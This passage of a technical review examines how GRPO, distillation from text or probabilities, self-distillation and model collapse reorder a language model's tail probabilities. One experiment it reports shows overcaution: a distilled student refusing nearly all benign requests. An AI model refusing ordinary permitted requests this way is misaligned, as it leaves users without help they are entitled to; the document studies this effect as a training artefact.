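| Dataset | Products | hit@10, GRPO | hit@10, with anchor | hit@500, GRPO | hit@500, with anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 3,459 | +0.44 | +0.92 | −5.14 | −0.70 |
| Industrial | 3,686 | +0.51 | +0.52 | −1.51 | +0.40 |
| Beauty | 12,101 | +0.47 | +0.68 | −0.49 | +0.23 |
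| Toys | 11,924 | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.04 | +0.42 |
| Sports | 18,357 | −0.18 | +0.09 | −0.67 | +0.23 |

The anchor removed most of the loss on Office and all of it elsewhere, and kept the improvement at the top. The share of chosen products that dropped out of the original top 500 fell from 14–22% to 5–8%. The anchor also worked with REINFORCE++, another policy-gradient algorithm, which lowered hit@500 on Office by almost 15 points without the anchor and by less than 2 points with it.

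This supports the diagnosis and shows that much of the reordering was not needed to obtain the reward. It is weaker evidence about the exact cause, because a term that preserves the old order would counteract almost any source of disorder.

### How far the catalogue result carries over

A penalty means something different in mathematical reasoning than in recommendation. A wrong proof is seldom the right proof of a similar theorem, but a product that one user passed over may be just what the next user wants. Chen and colleagues give this difference as the reason for the loss in recommendation. It is consistent with Peng and colleagues' finding that penalties alone raised a Qwen model's pass@256 in mathematics, whereas they were disastrous in the catalogue.

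The two measures also differ in that pass@256 depends on how much probability the right answers have, while hit@500 depends only on how many products rank above the right one. Penalising wrong answers can spread probability more evenly, which helps sampling, while disturbing the order of unlikely answers.

The contrast between the tasks isn't absolute either. Deng and colleagues found that penalties on nearly right solutions could hold back the right ones, a similar kind of spillover. Open-ended requests are probably more like recommendation than mathematics. If a user asks for a story and the reward model slightly prefers one of several good drafts, GRPO will give some of the others negative advantages, even though they may suit the next user's request. None of the experiments described here tests this with text.

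None of these studies reports a rank correlation over the full vocabulary on ordinary text, which would be the most direct measure of whether training rearranges the tail. Researchers would rank every token in the vocabulary at a given position under the base model and again under the trained one, then compute how closely the two orders agree. Meng and colleagues note that memory limits often prevent researchers from retrieving full distributions, but the calculation is otherwise simple.

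A single correlation would still be hard to interpret, because it would give a swap between the 40,000th and 40,001st tokens as much weight as one between the first and second, and some swaps would be numerical noise. A more useful measurement would report agreement separately for different ranges of base probability and compare it with the agreement between two runs of the same model. It should also use text that neither model wrote, because a trained model's own responses over-represent contexts in which its new top tokens have already been sampled.

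## Distillation from sampled text

Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's text changes the top token at more positions than reinforcement learning does, but that text contains very little information about the teacher's unlikely tokens. The probabilities the student gives to tokens missing from the text depend mostly on how it ranked them before fine-tuning and on how it generalises.

### The loss and the unseen tokens

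Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, derive the method from the forward KL divergence between the teacher's distribution P over whole responses and the student's distribution Q. One part of this divergence involves only the teacher, so training can't change it. The part that remains is

L = −Σ P(y | x) log Q(y | x)

The sum runs over every possible response, so it can't be computed. Developers instead estimate it from responses the teacher has generated, and L becomes the ordinary fine-tuning loss on that text. Kim and Rush, who introduced the method in 2016, used beam search to look for the teacher's most probable response to each input, so their students learned from an approximation of that response alone. Most of the recent work on reasoning models samples the responses at random.

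Suppose many of the teacher's texts pass through the same context, and a fraction f(v) of them continue with token v. If each logit could move independently, one training step would change the student's logits by

Δz_v = η (f(v) − q(v))

where q(v) is the student's current probability for v. If no text contains a token, f(v) is zero and its logit falls in proportion to the student's own probability for it, as an unsampled token's does after a reward in reinforcement learning. The teacher's probability for that token has no effect. Suppose the teacher considers token D four times as likely as token E, the student starts with E ahead, and neither token appears in the data. Training narrows the gap between them, but small steps never put D in front.

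As in reinforcement learning, an update in one context can reorder the unseen tokens in similar contexts because the parameters are shared. But the student's own representations determine which contexts count as similar, so the resulting order depends on how the student generalizes and need not match the teacher's.

In real data, almost every context beyond the first few tokens occurs only once, so f(v) is 1 for one token and 0 for the rest. Yan and colleagues point out that this can push the student the wrong way. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.01 and the student gives it 0.05, training should lower the student's probability, but a text that contains the token raises it. This error is noise rather than bias, because the average change is in the right direction. One text in a hundred raises the token's logit by 0.95η and the other ninety-nine lower it by 0.05η each, for an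 average change of −0.04η. The noise matters most for rare events, which may appear only once or twice in the data.

### The teacher's sampling settings

With enough data and a perfect fit, the student's distribution at T = 1 matches the one the teacher's texts were sampled from, after any temperature or truncation was applied. The table shows the result for token E in the five-token example when 1,000 of the teacher's texts reach that step.

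| Teacher's settings | Probability of E | Chance that E appears at least once |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.010 | over 99.99% |
| T = 0.7 | 0.0021 | 88% |
| T = 0.5 | 0.00023 | 21% |
| T = 1, top-p = 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

At T = 0.5, about four in five such datasets contain no instance of E. With truncation, E never appears, no matter how much text the teacher generates. Any probability the student then assigns to E comes from its earlier training.

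The student's sampling temperature multiplies the inherited one. If the teacher samples at T = 0.5 and users run the student at T = 0.5, the result matches the teacher at T = 0.25, where E has a probability of about 1 in 13 million. Real students don't fit their data perfectly, which counteracts this sharpening. In a toy model, *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) finds that an imperfect student trained with forward KL has a more spread-out distribution than its teacher.

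Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models*, describe the inherited sharpening as a trade-off between precision and recall. Precision is the average log-likelihood of the student's samples under the true distribution, and recall is the average log-likelihood of true samples under the student. They first used a true distribution with eight clusters, a teacher with four components and a student with one. A student trained on the true data scored −20.26 on precision and −2.64 on recall. A student trained on samples from a teacher that almost always chose its heaviest component scored −0.70 on precision and −42.45 on recall.

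That is an extreme case, because a student with one component could never have covered eight clusters. Cha and Cho then treated the output of a 1.7-billion-parameter language model as the true distribution, trained a 360-million-parameter teacher on it, and distilled that teacher into a 135-million-parameter student. As they made the teacher more selective, the student again gained precision and lost recall.

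Whether a higher sampling temperature is worthwhile depends on the task. Yan and colleagues sampled 50,000 mathematical responses from gpt-oss-120b at temperature 0.6 and another 50,000 at temperature 1, then trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on each set. The model trained on the temperature 1 responses scored 1.4 points higher on AIME 2024 and 4.2 points higher on AIME 2025. Doubling the number of responses added nothing on AIME 2024 and 2.8 points on AIME 2025.

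Yan and colleagues conclude from the higher training loss at T = 1 that more varied text is harder to learn, and they recommend training on low-temperature text first and more varied text later. But part of the difference in loss would remain even if the student matched the teacher exactly, because the loss cannot fall below the entropy of the text, which is higher at T = 1.

### Simple self-distillation

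A model can also be its own teacher. If it samples at T = 1 without truncation and then trains on the samples, f(v) equals q(v) on average, and the expected change in every logit is zero. Other sampling settings break this equality. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-30B-Instruct write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems. They set the temperature to 1.6, top-k to 20 and top-p to 0.8, and discarded only empty answers and one-line stubs. They then fine-tuned the same model on the remaining solutions without checking whether any of them worked.

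On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems, pass@1 rose from 42.4% to 55.3% and pass@5 from 53.5% to 71.6%. On the hard problems, pass@5 rose 23.0 points, from 31.1% to 54.1%, while pass@1 rose 15.3 points. So the model still produced different solutions to the same problem, although five samples are too few to test for rare ones.

The headline gain may be somewhat inflated, because Zhang and colleagues also used v6 to search for good settings. On the 374 problems of v5, pass@1 rose from 45.8% to 54.3%. The five other models they tested gained between 2.1 and 7.5 points on v6. One of those figures, a 5.3-point gain for GPT-OSS-20B, looks wrong, because no difficulty group in their breakdown gained more than 3.3 points.

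To see what training does at one position, let S be the set of tokens that survive truncation and K the total probability that the model in training gives to them. The loss then splits into two terms:

L = −log K − Σ f(v) log (q(v) / K)

where the sum runs over the tokens in S. The first term moves probability into S from everything outside it. Under a softmax K never reaches 1, so the pressure on the discarded tokens never quite stops. The second term sets the proportions within S, and a sampling temperature above 1 makes them more even.

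The size of S varies by position. Zhang and colleagues distinguish "locks", where only one token is right, from "forks", where several tokens begin workable solutions. At a lock, S may hold a single token, so training mainly removes the tail. At a fork, S holds several tokens, and training keeps them and makes their probabilities more even.

### Why one global temperature cannot do this

Suppose the right token at a lock has a probability of 0.90, and three good tokens at a fork have probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20. In both cases, 100 useless tokens share the remaining 0.10 equally.

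| Sampling rule | Right token at the lock | Third good token at the fork |
|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 0.9999 | 0.14 |
| T = 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| T = 2 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Keep the top 90%, then T = 2 | 1.00 | 0.27 |

A low temperature makes the correct token at the lock more likely, but it also makes the third option at the fork rarer. A high temperature makes the useless tokens more likely at both positions. Keeping only the top 90% of the probability before raising the temperature leaves one token at the lock and three at the fork, so the high temperature has no effect at the lock.

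Ordinary decoders apply the temperature before truncation, so raising it lets more tokens through in every context. Zhang and colleagues prove that temperature, top-k and top-p, each applied once in any fixed order, amount to keeping the model's highest-ranked tokens and raising their probabilities to a single power. Such a decoder can't keep a low-ranked token without keeping all those above it, and it can't sharpen the distribution in one context while flattening it in another. In a toy problem that requires passing one fork and three locks, the original model succeeded 8.3% of the time at its best temperature, 0.64. After self-distillation, it succeeded 13.8% of the time at its new best temperature, 2.09.

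For the real model, varying the temperature without training moved pass@1 only between 41.3% and 43.5%, and the trained model scored 11.8 points above the best of these. This is good evidence that no single temperature can match the trained model. It doesn't show that training was necessary, because a decoder could apply the full set of sampling steps twice, first with the training settings and then with the evaluation settings. If the model fitted its training data perfectly, as the theory assumes, doing this with the original model would give exactly the same distribution as training. On this account, self-distillation trims the tail and leaves the remaining tokens in their original order of probability.

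Another experiment suggests that this account is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues sampled at T = 2 with no truncation, and about 62% of the outputs contained no usable code. Fine-tuning on these outputs still raised pass@1 to 48.1% and pass@5 to 64.0%, so correct solutions evidently weren't the main source of the gain. But without truncation, a perfectly fitted student would behave like the original model at twice the temperature, and raising the decoding temperature would do the same without training. If the temperature sweep went that high, the extra points must have come from something else, such as an incomplete fit or updates that carried over between contexts.

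Training also affected other tasks. The two 30-billion-parameter models changed little outside competitive programming, but the smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 47.5% to 31.7% on shell-scripting problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct began to answer mathematics questions with blocks of code and scored close to zero on AIME. Zhang and colleagues confirm that the trained model has less probability in its tail and more usable alternatives near the top. However, they measured cumulative probability, entropy and the number of surviving tokens, which would not show a change in the order of tokens in the tail.

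### Coverage after distillation and after reinforcement learning

A separate teacher can supply responses that the student would almost never produce. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) asked whether this is why distillation often raises pass@k at large k when RLVR does not. They sampled 256 responses per problem from Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. For the smaller model, RLVR raised accuracy on MATH500 by 12 to 14 points, depending on the evaluation, and left pass@256 at about 97%.

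Kim and colleagues compared two distilled versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek had trained one on about 800,000 responses from its R1 model. Kim and colleagues trained the other on QwQ-32B's responses, using only training problems that the base model had solved at least once in 256 attempts. They reasoned that this model could learn the teacher's style of reasoning but no new mathematics.

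The DeepSeek version did better than the base model at every k. On AIME 2025, its pass@256 was 70.0%. The base model's was 56.7%, and another 256 attempts did not raise it. The reasoning-only version raised accuracy on MATH500 from 60% to 68%, but its advantage shrank as k grew, and in some cases the base model overtook it. Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation widens coverage only when it brings new knowledge.

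The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge. The reasoning-only version learned from a different teacher and from at most 30,000 responses, less than 4% of the number DeepSeek used. It also never trained on the problems that were hardest for the base model. Training on more text or harder problems might have widened coverage without any new facts.

Kim and colleagues also report that both RLVR and reasoning-only distillation reduced success on the hardest problems. Of 18 problems that the base model had solved between one and four times in 256 attempts, the RLVR model never solved 3, the DeepSeek version never solved 2, and the reasoning-only version never solved 7. Some of these losses would occur without any training. A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average has a 37% chance of never solving it in 256 new attempts. If the 18 problems were spread evenly between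 one and four successes, on average between two and three would drop to zero by chance, and only the reasoning-only figure clearly exceeds this.

In a further test, they fine-tuned the base model on up to eight of its own correct responses per problem. This trains the model toward the base model's distribution conditional on being right, which ideal reinforcement learning also approaches as the KL penalty vanishes. Accuracy rose from 64.0% to 74.7% on the training problems, but only from 62.6% to 63.4% on new ones. When they fine-tuned the base model on the RLVR model's responses instead, accuracy on new problems reached 74.2%, almost level with the RLVR model itself.

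Kim and colleagues infer that RLVR produces good responses that the base model's distribution had lacked, but eight samples per problem are too few to establish that. The experiment shows that filtering a small sample of the model's own text is a poor substitute for RLVR, which keeps sampling as the model changes. This result contrasts with the large gains from unfiltered self-distillation, but the models, tasks and sampling settings all differ, so it's unclear which of these differences matters.

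Later work supports the broad pattern. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov et al., 2026) used the same questions for both methods and found that reinforcement learning usually raised pass@1 more, while distillation raised pass@k more at large k. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning gave the highest accuracy.

### Loss of variety before reinforcement learning

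In practice, distillation also usually comes before reinforcement learning, and this sequence can fail if distillation goes on too long. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on solutions to 5,000 programming problems, with reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. They stopped at five points between 1.0 and 5.8 passes through the data, then trained each version for 400 steps with GRPO. The table gives averages over three runs.

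| Passes through the data | Entropy before RL | Pass@1 before RL | Highest pass@10 during RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% |

The version that looked best before reinforcement learning performed worst afterward. Aphale and Liu attribute this to groups in which every response gets the same reward, which provide no signal. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the responses in a group of g all succeed or all fail with probability p^g + (1 − p)^g. With groups of eight, more than half provide no signal once p falls below about 0.083. During GRPO, the most heavily fine-tuned version fell to a pass@1 of 2%, at which about 85% of groups contain no success.

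DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B did not fail this way under the same procedure. Its pass@1 started between 35% and 41%, a range in which at most about 3% of groups are useless, and every version improved slightly under GRPO.

The formula explains why a failed run doesn't recover, but not why it failed. The most heavily fine-tuned Qwen version started at 18.7%, well above the threshold, so something else must have driven it down. Low entropy may have contributed, but Aphale and Liu measured entropy only at the first token of the response, which is weak evidence about variety throughout a program. Neither a KL penalty nor a smoothed fine-tuning loss rescued this version.

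The damage also looks smaller in a second evaluation. With 128 samples per problem instead of 20, pass@10 after GRPO was 59.7% for the least fine-tuned version and 55.3% for the most. Before GRPO, each of the five versions solved between 90% and 93% of problems within 64 attempts. The versions fine-tuned for longer could therefore still produce the right answers, but GRPO then worked less well on them.

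### Repeated training on model output

When each model learns from text generated by the previous one, sampling losses can accumulate. Shumailov and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration of this "model collapse" in 2024. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), they distinguished an early stage, in which information about the tail of the distribution disappears, from a late stage, in which the output narrows to a small part of its original range.

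The five-token example shows how this can happen without any change of temperature. Suppose each generation draws 100 tokens from the last and takes their frequencies as its new probabilities. Token E is missing from the first sample with probability 0.37, and once its frequency is zero it can never return. Chance can also reorder the tokens that survive. E has about a 5% chance of turning up more often than D, although D is four times as likely to be drawn, and the next generation then inherits the new order. A language model is less likely to lose E permanently, because the softmax leaves E some probability and other contexts may help to restore it.

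A low temperature makes the loss systematic. If every generation samples at T = 0.5 and its successor fits the samples perfectly, the power doubles each time and reaches 8 after three generations. E, which started with one-sixtieth of A's probability, then has less than a hundred-trillionth of it. In this case, the tokens stay in the same order of probability as long as they still appear in the samples.

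*SynthSentry* (2026), summarising earlier work, reports that model collapse cuts off the far tail instead of shrinking the whole tail proportionally, and that language models stay fluent while becoming less factually accurate. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) cites experiments in which vocabulary, syntax and meaning became less varied over generations of synthetic text.

The risk to real models depends on whether developers keep the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse no longer occurs when developers add synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing it. In the example, ten instances of E in the original sample would stay in the training set permanently, though their share of it would decline. *Position* (2025), a paper on the meaning of "model collapse", also states that error on real data grows without limit when synthetic data replaces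 the real data, but not when it is added to it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes keeping human data as the standard remedy.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is more pessimistic, showing that collapse generally persists in a mixture of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. The disagreement is partly over what collapse means. In the more optimistic work, a model avoids collapse if its error stays bounded over the generations. *Strong Model Collapse* compares training on a mixture with training on real data alone, and by that standard a model can collapse in a single generation.

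*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) gives conditions under which accumulating data prevents collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero. It also constructs artificial cases in which those conditions fail and collapse is arbitrarily fast. Even when the average error is bounded, errors on rare outputs can be large, because these outputs contribute little to the average.

Even a direct count of rare outputs can mislead, because a category can keep its overall probability while the outputs within it change. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026), small image generators trained for six rounds on fixed amounts of real and synthetic pictures of clothing. Afterwards, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original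 share. Noise added to the synthetic examples had pushed other items over the classifier's boundary into the bag category and made the typical bags less typical.

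## Distillation from a teacher's probabilities

When a student learns from the teacher's probability for every token instead of from sampled text, the training signal includes how the teacher ranks low-probability tokens, although most of these tokens have very little weight.

### The push on each logit

Let P be the teacher's distribution at one position and q the student's. If each logit could move independently, a training step on forward KL would change the student's logits by

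Δz_v = η (P(v) − q(v))

Distillation from text uses the same formula, with the token's frequency f(v) in place of P(v). On average f(v) equals P(v), so training on the teacher's probabilities removes the sampling noise without changing the expected direction of training.

Suppose the teacher gives token D a probability of 0.04 and token E 0.01, and the student has these reversed. Training on text that contains neither token could not correct the order, but training on the teacher's probabilities with η = 1 moves D above E after about 32 steps. If all four probabilities were a thousand times smaller, this would take about 32,000 steps. Forward KL therefore favors the correct order throughout the tail, but training corrects the order at a speed proportional to the probabilities. Since most contexts in real text occur only once, the order of the far tail must still depend mainly on parameters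 shared between contexts.

Reverse KL gives a different step:

Δz_v = η q(v) [log (P(v) / q(v)) + KL(q ‖ P)]

This is the expected policy-gradient update when each token's advantage is log (P(v) / q(v)). The factor q(v) makes the update very small for any token to which the student gives a very low probability, even if the teacher gives it a high one.

In this example, the vocabulary has two tokens, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The table shows the first update to the second token's logit and the number of steps before the student gives that token a probability of at least 0.1, both with η = 1.

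| Student's initial probability | Push, forward KL | Push, reverse KL | Steps, forward KL | Steps, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.032 | 8 | 22 |
| 0.0001 | 0.20 | 0.00078 | 20 | about 760 |
| 0.000001 | 0.20 | 0.000012 | 31 | about 44,000 |

When the student starts at (0.9999, 0.0001), the push under reverse KL is about 250 times weaker than under forward KL. Both losses are lowest when the student gives the token a probability of 0.2, but under reverse KL the student can take so long to get there that training ends first.

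### On-policy distillation

Reverse KL suits on-policy distillation because it weights tokens by the student's probabilities, which happens automatically when the student generates the text. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a simple version in which a token's advantage is the teacher's log-probability for it minus the student's. The teacher scores only the tokens that the student sampled, so a token with a student probability of 0.0001 would be scored about once in 10,000 visits to the same context.

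According to the post, reverse KL works within the "initialization's support", meaning the tokens the student already produces with some frequency. Thinking Machines therefore first fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 student on 400,000 prompts with responses from a larger model, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70%. Extrapolating from a trend, the company estimated that reaching the same score with more fine-tuning would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation.

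### How slowly reverse KL learns unlikely tokens

A gradient that is small at the start of training might grow quickly, so it doesn't by itself prove that learning will be slow. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (Strauss, Fowl and Razin, 2026) works out how long the slow phase lasts. It first shows that under forward KL, the total size of the gradient on the logits is proportional to the total variation distance between teacher and student, so the gradient vanishes only when the two agree. Under reverse KL, the gradient can come arbitrarily close to zero while teacher and student disagree almost completely.

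Suppose the teacher gives the second of two tokens a probability of 0.999 and the student gives it 10⁻⁹. The gradient on the student's logit for that token has a magnitude of about 1 under forward KL and about 3 × 10⁻⁸ under reverse KL. The reverse KL divergence is large, at about 6.9 nats, but small changes in the logits hardly affect it, so gradient descent on it makes almost no progress.

Strauss and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise an unlikely token's probability grows with the logarithm of 1/q under forward KL, where q is the student's initial probability for that token. Under reverse KL, it grows at least as fast as a power of 1/q divided by that logarithm. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is similarly slow because it compares the student with the average of the student and the teacher. An equal mixture of the forward and reverse losses is about as fast as forward KL alone.

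However, the guaranteed gap depends heavily on vocabulary size. The power is 1/(1 + ln(N − 1)) for N tokens, which is 1 for the two-token example but about 0.085 for a vocabulary of 50,000. At that power, making a token a million times rarer multiplies the power term by only about three. This is a lower bound, so the true delay may be much longer. The proof also treats each logit as a separate parameter, so evidence from real networks matters more.

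### New knowledge and familiar solutions

Strauss and colleagues tested the prediction on programming interfaces newer than the student, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, which came out in September 2024. They collected 96 Python functions and similar interfaces that first appeared between October 2024 and April 2025, and wrote 480 short programs that each stop just before the name of one of them. The teacher was Qwen3-8B-Base with extra training on these interfaces.

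The main results cover prompts for which the student initially gave the first token of the correct name a probability of at most 0.001. With forward KL, or with the equal mixture, the student soon named the right interface as often as the teacher did. It learned much more slowly with reverse KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence. The researchers computed every divergence over the full vocabulary, so a failure to sample the right token cannot explain the delay. These results are for the training prompts, so they show how fast the student learned the names but not how well it could use them in new programs.

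On mathematics, reverse KL matched or beat forward KL. Strauss and colleagues trained Qwen3 students with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on 7,500 MATH problems, using teachers with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Before this training, the students solved 13.0% and 23.3% of the MATH500 test problems. As the teacher got larger, the advantage of reverse KL grew, and students trained with forward KL became less accurate.

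The tokens whose probability rose most under reverse KL usually already had a high probability under the student. Under forward KL, many had started with a low probability, especially with the largest teacher. Strauss and colleagues suggest that forward KL trains a small student to begin lines of reasoning that it cannot complete, while reverse KL favours the teacher's solutions that the student can already carry out. This explanation fits the results, but the team did not test it by changing which tokens the student learned.

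Rearranging the student's tail is therefore useful when the tail contains the right answer and the student can continue correctly after it. The name of an interface meets that condition, since producing the name is most of the task. The opening of an unfamiliar proof may not, since the student could still fail to complete the proof.

### Distillation over whole responses

In token-level distillation, the teacher and student compare next-token distributions separately at each position. Sequence-level distillation instead minimises the reverse KL between their distributions over whole responses, so the update for a token also depends on how far the two models would disagree about the rest of the response. Strauss and colleagues show that this is equivalent to token-level reverse KL with an altered teacher:

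P̄(v) ∝ P(v) exp(−R(v))

R(v) is the reverse KL between the student's and the teacher's distributions over everything that could follow token v. Sequence-level distillation therefore favours tokens after which the student's distribution is already close to the teacher's, even if the teacher gives those tokens low probability. Strauss and colleagues call this "future agreement bias".

The difference between the two models adds up over more tokens in a longer answer. Suppose a teacher begins a refusal with probability 0.175 and a helpful answer with probability 0.825. If the models differ by an average of 0.05 nats per token, a 40-token refusal has an R of 2 and a 200-token answer has an R of 10. The altered teacher then begins a refusal with probability 0.998.

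A similar effect appeared when Strauss and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student on 6,000 requests, half harmful and half benign. The eight-billion-parameter teacher refused 17.5% of the benign requests. After sequence-level distillation, the student refused nearly all of them. Token-level distillation moved the student's refusal rates towards the teacher's under all three divergences. The over-refusal also occurred with a pair of Gemma 3 models.

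A simpler task shows how strongly the bias can override the teacher. The student must choose A or B fifteen times, and only an unbroken run of A's is correct. The teacher chooses A with probability 0.9999 at each step, but if the first choice is B, it picks at random from then on. The student starts out choosing at random, so its probabilities already match the teacher's after a first B, but after a first A they diverge by about 3.9 nats at each of the fourteen remaining steps, or 55 in total. The teacher's preference for A at the first step is only 9.2 nats, so the first updates favour B.

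A transformer trained on this task did give nearly all its probability to B at first, and corrected the mistake only after learning the later steps. Strauss and colleagues prove that the delay in an idealised version grows exponentially with the square of the number of steps. The bias disappears once the student matches the teacher everywhere, because every R(v) is then zero, but a real training run may stop long before that.

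The same bias can help when the teacher seldom uses a good option. In an arithmetic task, the teacher called a calculator in only 7.2% of its responses. The student trained with sequence-level distillation called it for almost every problem and became more accurate than the teacher. Further training should eventually reverse this improvement, because the loss is lowest only when the student copies the teacher.

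### Covering modes and picking modes

The usual summary is that forward KL makes a student cover all the modes (local peaks) of the teacher's distribution, while reverse KL makes it pick some of them. This is accurate when the student cannot represent the teacher's distribution. For example, if that distribution has two separate peaks and the student can form only one, forward KL favours a broad peak across both, including the space between them, while reverse KL favours a narrow peak on one.

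At a single position, however, a student can usually come close to any ordinary next-token distribution, and both losses would then lead to the same result with enough training. In the interface experiment, the student trained with reverse KL failed to learn a token that the teacher strongly favoured, because it started with too little probability on that token. The student's initial probabilities therefore affect the result as much as the tokens the teacher favours.

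The refusal experiment contradicts the summary more directly. The student concentrated on one type of response, as the summary predicts, but it was the type the teacher produced less often. Reverse KL eventually penalises outputs to which the teacher assigns low probability, but over whole responses it can first make some of them much more common.

### Truncated teachers

Storing a teacher's full distributions is impractical for large datasets. Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Logit Sampling*, estimate that it would take 128 petabytes to store Llama 3's probabilities for a trillion tokens of text. The obvious alternative is to keep only the k most probable tokens at each position. If these tokens together have a probability of S under the teacher, the step on forward KL becomes

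Δz_v = η (P(v) − S q(v)) for the k stored tokens

Δz_v = −η S q(v) for every other token

The first expression is zero when q(v) equals P(v)/S, so the student learns to give the top tokens too much probability. In the five-token example, keeping only A and B, with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.25, gives S = 0.85. The student's target is then 0.71 for A, 0.29 for B and zero for the others. The loss doesn't distinguish C from E, and the probability of both keeps falling.

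Anshumann and colleagues measured the damage by training 300-million-parameter students with a 3-billion-parameter teacher. They report each student's loss on ordinary text and its calibration error, which is the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy.

| Signal from the teacher | Loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None (text only) | 2.81 | 1.2% |
| Top 12 tokens | 2.87 | 4.7% |
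| Top 50 tokens | 2.80 | 2.2% |
| Top 300 tokens | 2.76 | 1.5% |
| About 12 tokens sampled at random | 2.75 | 0.8% |
| Full distribution | 2.75 | 0.7% |

A student trained on only the teacher's top 12 tokens did worse than a model trained without a teacher. Truncation does harm partly by inflating the top probabilities and partly by losing information about the tail. To separate these effects, Anshumann and colleagues added a "ghost token" that stands for all the discarded tokens together. This gives the top tokens the right probabilities but leaves the student to divide the rest as it already does. With 50 tokens stored, adding the ghost token closed 59% of the gap in loss between training without a teacher and training on the full distribution, compared with 5% for plain truncation. The remaining gap suggests that the proportions within the tail also matter.

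They solve this by drawing tokens at random from the teacher's distribution and using the frequencies as targets. A token with a probability of 0.01 then appears in 1% of the draws on average, so the expected gradient is the same as with the full distribution. Each position in effect gets many sampled next tokens instead of the single one in ordinary text. For one batch, the angle to the full gradient was 4 degrees with about 12 distinct sampled tokens per position, 58 degrees with the 12 most probable tokens, and still 30 degrees with the 300 most probable.

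Random sampling removes the bias, but it still seldom selects rare tokens. With fifty draws per position, a token with a probability of one in a million would appear at about one position in 20,000. Drawing rare tokens more often and reducing their weight to compensate is also unbiased, but it adds noise. When Anshumann and colleagues sampled uniformly from the whole vocabulary, training diverged.

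Truncation is riskier with reverse KL than with forward KL. Ni, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, distilled small models for function calling, in which a model writes structured requests to outside software. Training collapsed with a top-k version of reverse KL but stayed stable with forward KL. A short calculation suggests one reason. If the loss omits tokens outside the top k, it becomes the sum of q(v) log (q(v) / P(v)) over the top k, which is lowest when each q(v) is P(v)/e. At that minimum, the student gives at least 63% of its probability to the omitted tokens.

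Top-k forward KL has no loss terms for tokens outside the teacher's top k, and Ni and colleagues attribute its stability to ignoring this tail. Training still lowers the probability of those tokens through the softmax. Their method adds a penalty on tokens to which the student gives high probability but which are outside the teacher's top 100. On ACEBench, a function-calling benchmark, it raised the score of a 0.6-billion-parameter student from 36.8 to 39.0, and from 50.0 to 53.0 after reinforcement learning. Random sampling did slightly worse than plain top-100 forward KL in this comparison. The top 100 tokens omit little of the teacher's probability, so there may have been little bias for sampling to remove.

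### Giving the tail its own weight

Even with the full distribution, tokens in the tail contribute little to forward KL. Dasgupta, Cohn and Baldwin (2026), in *Don't Ignore the Tail*, separate the divergence into two parts:

KL(P ‖ q) = D₁ + αD₂

D₁ compares the teacher and student on the probabilities of the teacher's top K tokens and the total probability of the remaining tokens, the tail. α is the teacher's total tail probability, and D₂ is the forward KL between the teacher's and student's tails, each rescaled to sum to one. Dasgupta and colleagues multiply the second term, αD₂, by a constant β and divide it by the average α in the text, so that the tail still affects the loss when its total probability is small.

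In the earlier example, D took about 32 steps to overtake E. If K is 2, the tail is C, D and E, with a total probability of 0.15. With β = 2 and an average α of 0.15, the weight on the tail is about 13, and D overtakes E in three steps. The loss is still lowest when the student matches the teacher's distribution, so the extra weight changes how fast the student learns the tail but not what it should eventually learn. The weight also multiplies the push on every tail token by a similar factor, so the student still learns a tail token far more slowly than one a million times more common.

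The extra terms in the gradient add up to zero over the tail, because D₂ depends only on the proportions within it. Their direct effect is therefore to correct those proportions, and so the ranking within the tail, although Dasgupta and colleagues describe the method as raising the student's tail probability when it is too low. The anchor that Chen and colleagues used to protect the ranking of a shop's catalogue has the same form, but it preserves the model's own earlier proportions instead of adopting a teacher's.

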